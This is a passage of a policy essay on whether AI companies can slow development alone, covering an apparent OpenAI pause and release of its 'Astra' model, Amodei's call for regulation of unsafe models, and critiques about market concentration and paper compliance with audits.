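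A company acting alone also faces the weakest-link problem. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, argues that every week a company holds back, its competitors can win over its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was very good at hacking. Outside testers then said they could not tell whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it. Rodriguez adds that since 2025 OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

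Amodei argues that a visible example puts pressure on others, and that the law should then bind everyone. He rejects a complete halt, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes his reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He wants regulators to be able to block the training or release of models that fail safety requirements. Such a law would meet two of Kapoor and Narayanan's three tests for an extraordinary intervention, since it would act before any harm occurred and restrict companies that had caused none. It would not meet the third, because it would pass through normal lawmaking.

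Tech Trenches objects that the costs of such a law would fall unevenly, because a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford testing and waiting periods much more easily than a small competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about market concentration. Mowshowitz has the opposite worry, that companies could satisfy the testing and audit rules on paper without becoming safer. Anthropic could answer part of both complaints without waiting for a law, by letting an outside evaluator attack its classifiers before and after the pause and publishing the miss rates together with the rate it requires for release.
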